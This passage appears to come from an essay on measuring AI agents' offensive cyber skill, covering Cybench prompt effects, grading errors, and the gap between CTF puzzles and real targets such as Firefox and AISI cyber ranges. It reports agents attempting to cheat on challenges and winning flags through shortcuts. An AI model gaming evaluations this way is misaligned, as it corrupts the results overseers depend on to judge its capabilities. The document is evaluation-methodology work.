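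Some current models still score well below the ceiling on Cybench. Across 22 models, Kouremetis and colleagues found average clean solve rates of 26% to 36% on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Even Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic had reported a score near 100%, solved between 12 and 17 of the 23 cleanly, depending on the prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't report checking its results for cheating. But they gave their agents only one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each task, which could account for much of the difference. Whether Cybench has room to show a prompt's effect therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

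Grading errors matter more when agents solve nearly every task. Anthropic found that it had marked some correct Cybench submissions as wrong, and warns that its corrected figures may not match earlier ones. If an agent solves 98% of tasks, a grader that wrongly rejects 2% of correct flags nearly doubles the agent's apparent failure rate. If the grader rejects flags because they have extra text around them, it could also penalise a prompt that makes agents write more.

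### What a higher score supports

A prompt can clearly change a score. The best evidence is that the rules against cheating cut the share of runs with a cheating attempt from 33.0% to 8.5%, far more than chance could explain. The evidence for reasoning prompts is weaker and depends on the model and harness, but it is strong enough that a score is hard to interpret when its report omits the prompt.

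A model may also be able to solve more tasks than it solves under a single prompt. A genuine solve under any prompt proves that the model can do the task in at least one setting, but a failure does not prove that it cannot, because another prompt or attempt might have worked. Some of the 22 single-prompt solves in *Reveree* were probably luck, but even a lucky solve shows that success was possible. It therefore makes sense to estimate the most a model could do by combining results from several prompts, after removing flags that came from shortcuts.

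If an agent solves a challenge with only one of four prompts, that suggests it is capable of solving it but may not do so reliably. One attempt in each setting isn't enough to tell whether ReAct enabled GPT-5.4 to solve seven more challenges every time or slightly raised its chances on many, perhaps without making it dependable on any.

The harness limits what a comparison can show as well, and Benkraouda and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis in others.

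A study that met all these objections wouldn't have to be very expensive. Suppose testers ran 60 new challenges five times with each of two prompts in each of two harnesses. The 1,200 runs would cost at most $3,600 under the $3-per-run limit used in *Reveree*. With the run-to-run variation described earlier, the testers could expect to detect a difference of about seven points in each harness, or five points overall, on those challenges. They could also measure reliability directly by counting how many challenges each agent solved in all five runs. Sixty challenges would still be a small sample of those an agent might face.

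### Beyond CTF challenges

A CTF challenge is a poor imitation of an attack on a real system. It has a deliberate flaw and a known solution, and a program checks whether the agent has succeeded. Usually nobody is defending the target, so a failed attempt uses up only tokens and time. On a defended network, a failed attempt could alert someone who then blocks the agent's access. A prompt that increases solves by making the agent keep trying might therefore do well in a CTF test but badly on a defended network.

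Opus 4.6 had a near-perfect score on Cybench's CTF puzzles but reproduced only 67% of known flaws on CyberGym, which uses real open-source software. When Anthropic asked it to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did much better on both CyberGym and the Firefox task, so CTF skill and real-world skill may well rise together from one model to the next. But a model's reliability on puzzles isn't a measure of its reliability on other targets.

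Small changes in a realistic task can also have surprising effects. Anthropic built a test from 50 groups of Firefox crashes, then removed the two most exploitable bugs. This should have made the test harder, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher on the reduced version. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had been spending its effort on those two bugs, which looked promising but which it couldn't turn into working attacks. If that is right, a prompt that helps an agent focus could help on one version of the task and hurt on the other.

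Testers are moving towards more realistic targets. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results on ExploitBench and the Firefox test. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should go beyond CTF challenges and undefended systems to include active defenders.

UK AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, and its hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Because the models repeated the task, this result is better evidence of reliability than a single CTF score. But it compares models, not prompts, so it doesn't show whether asking for written reasoning would make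 an agent more reliable on such a network.
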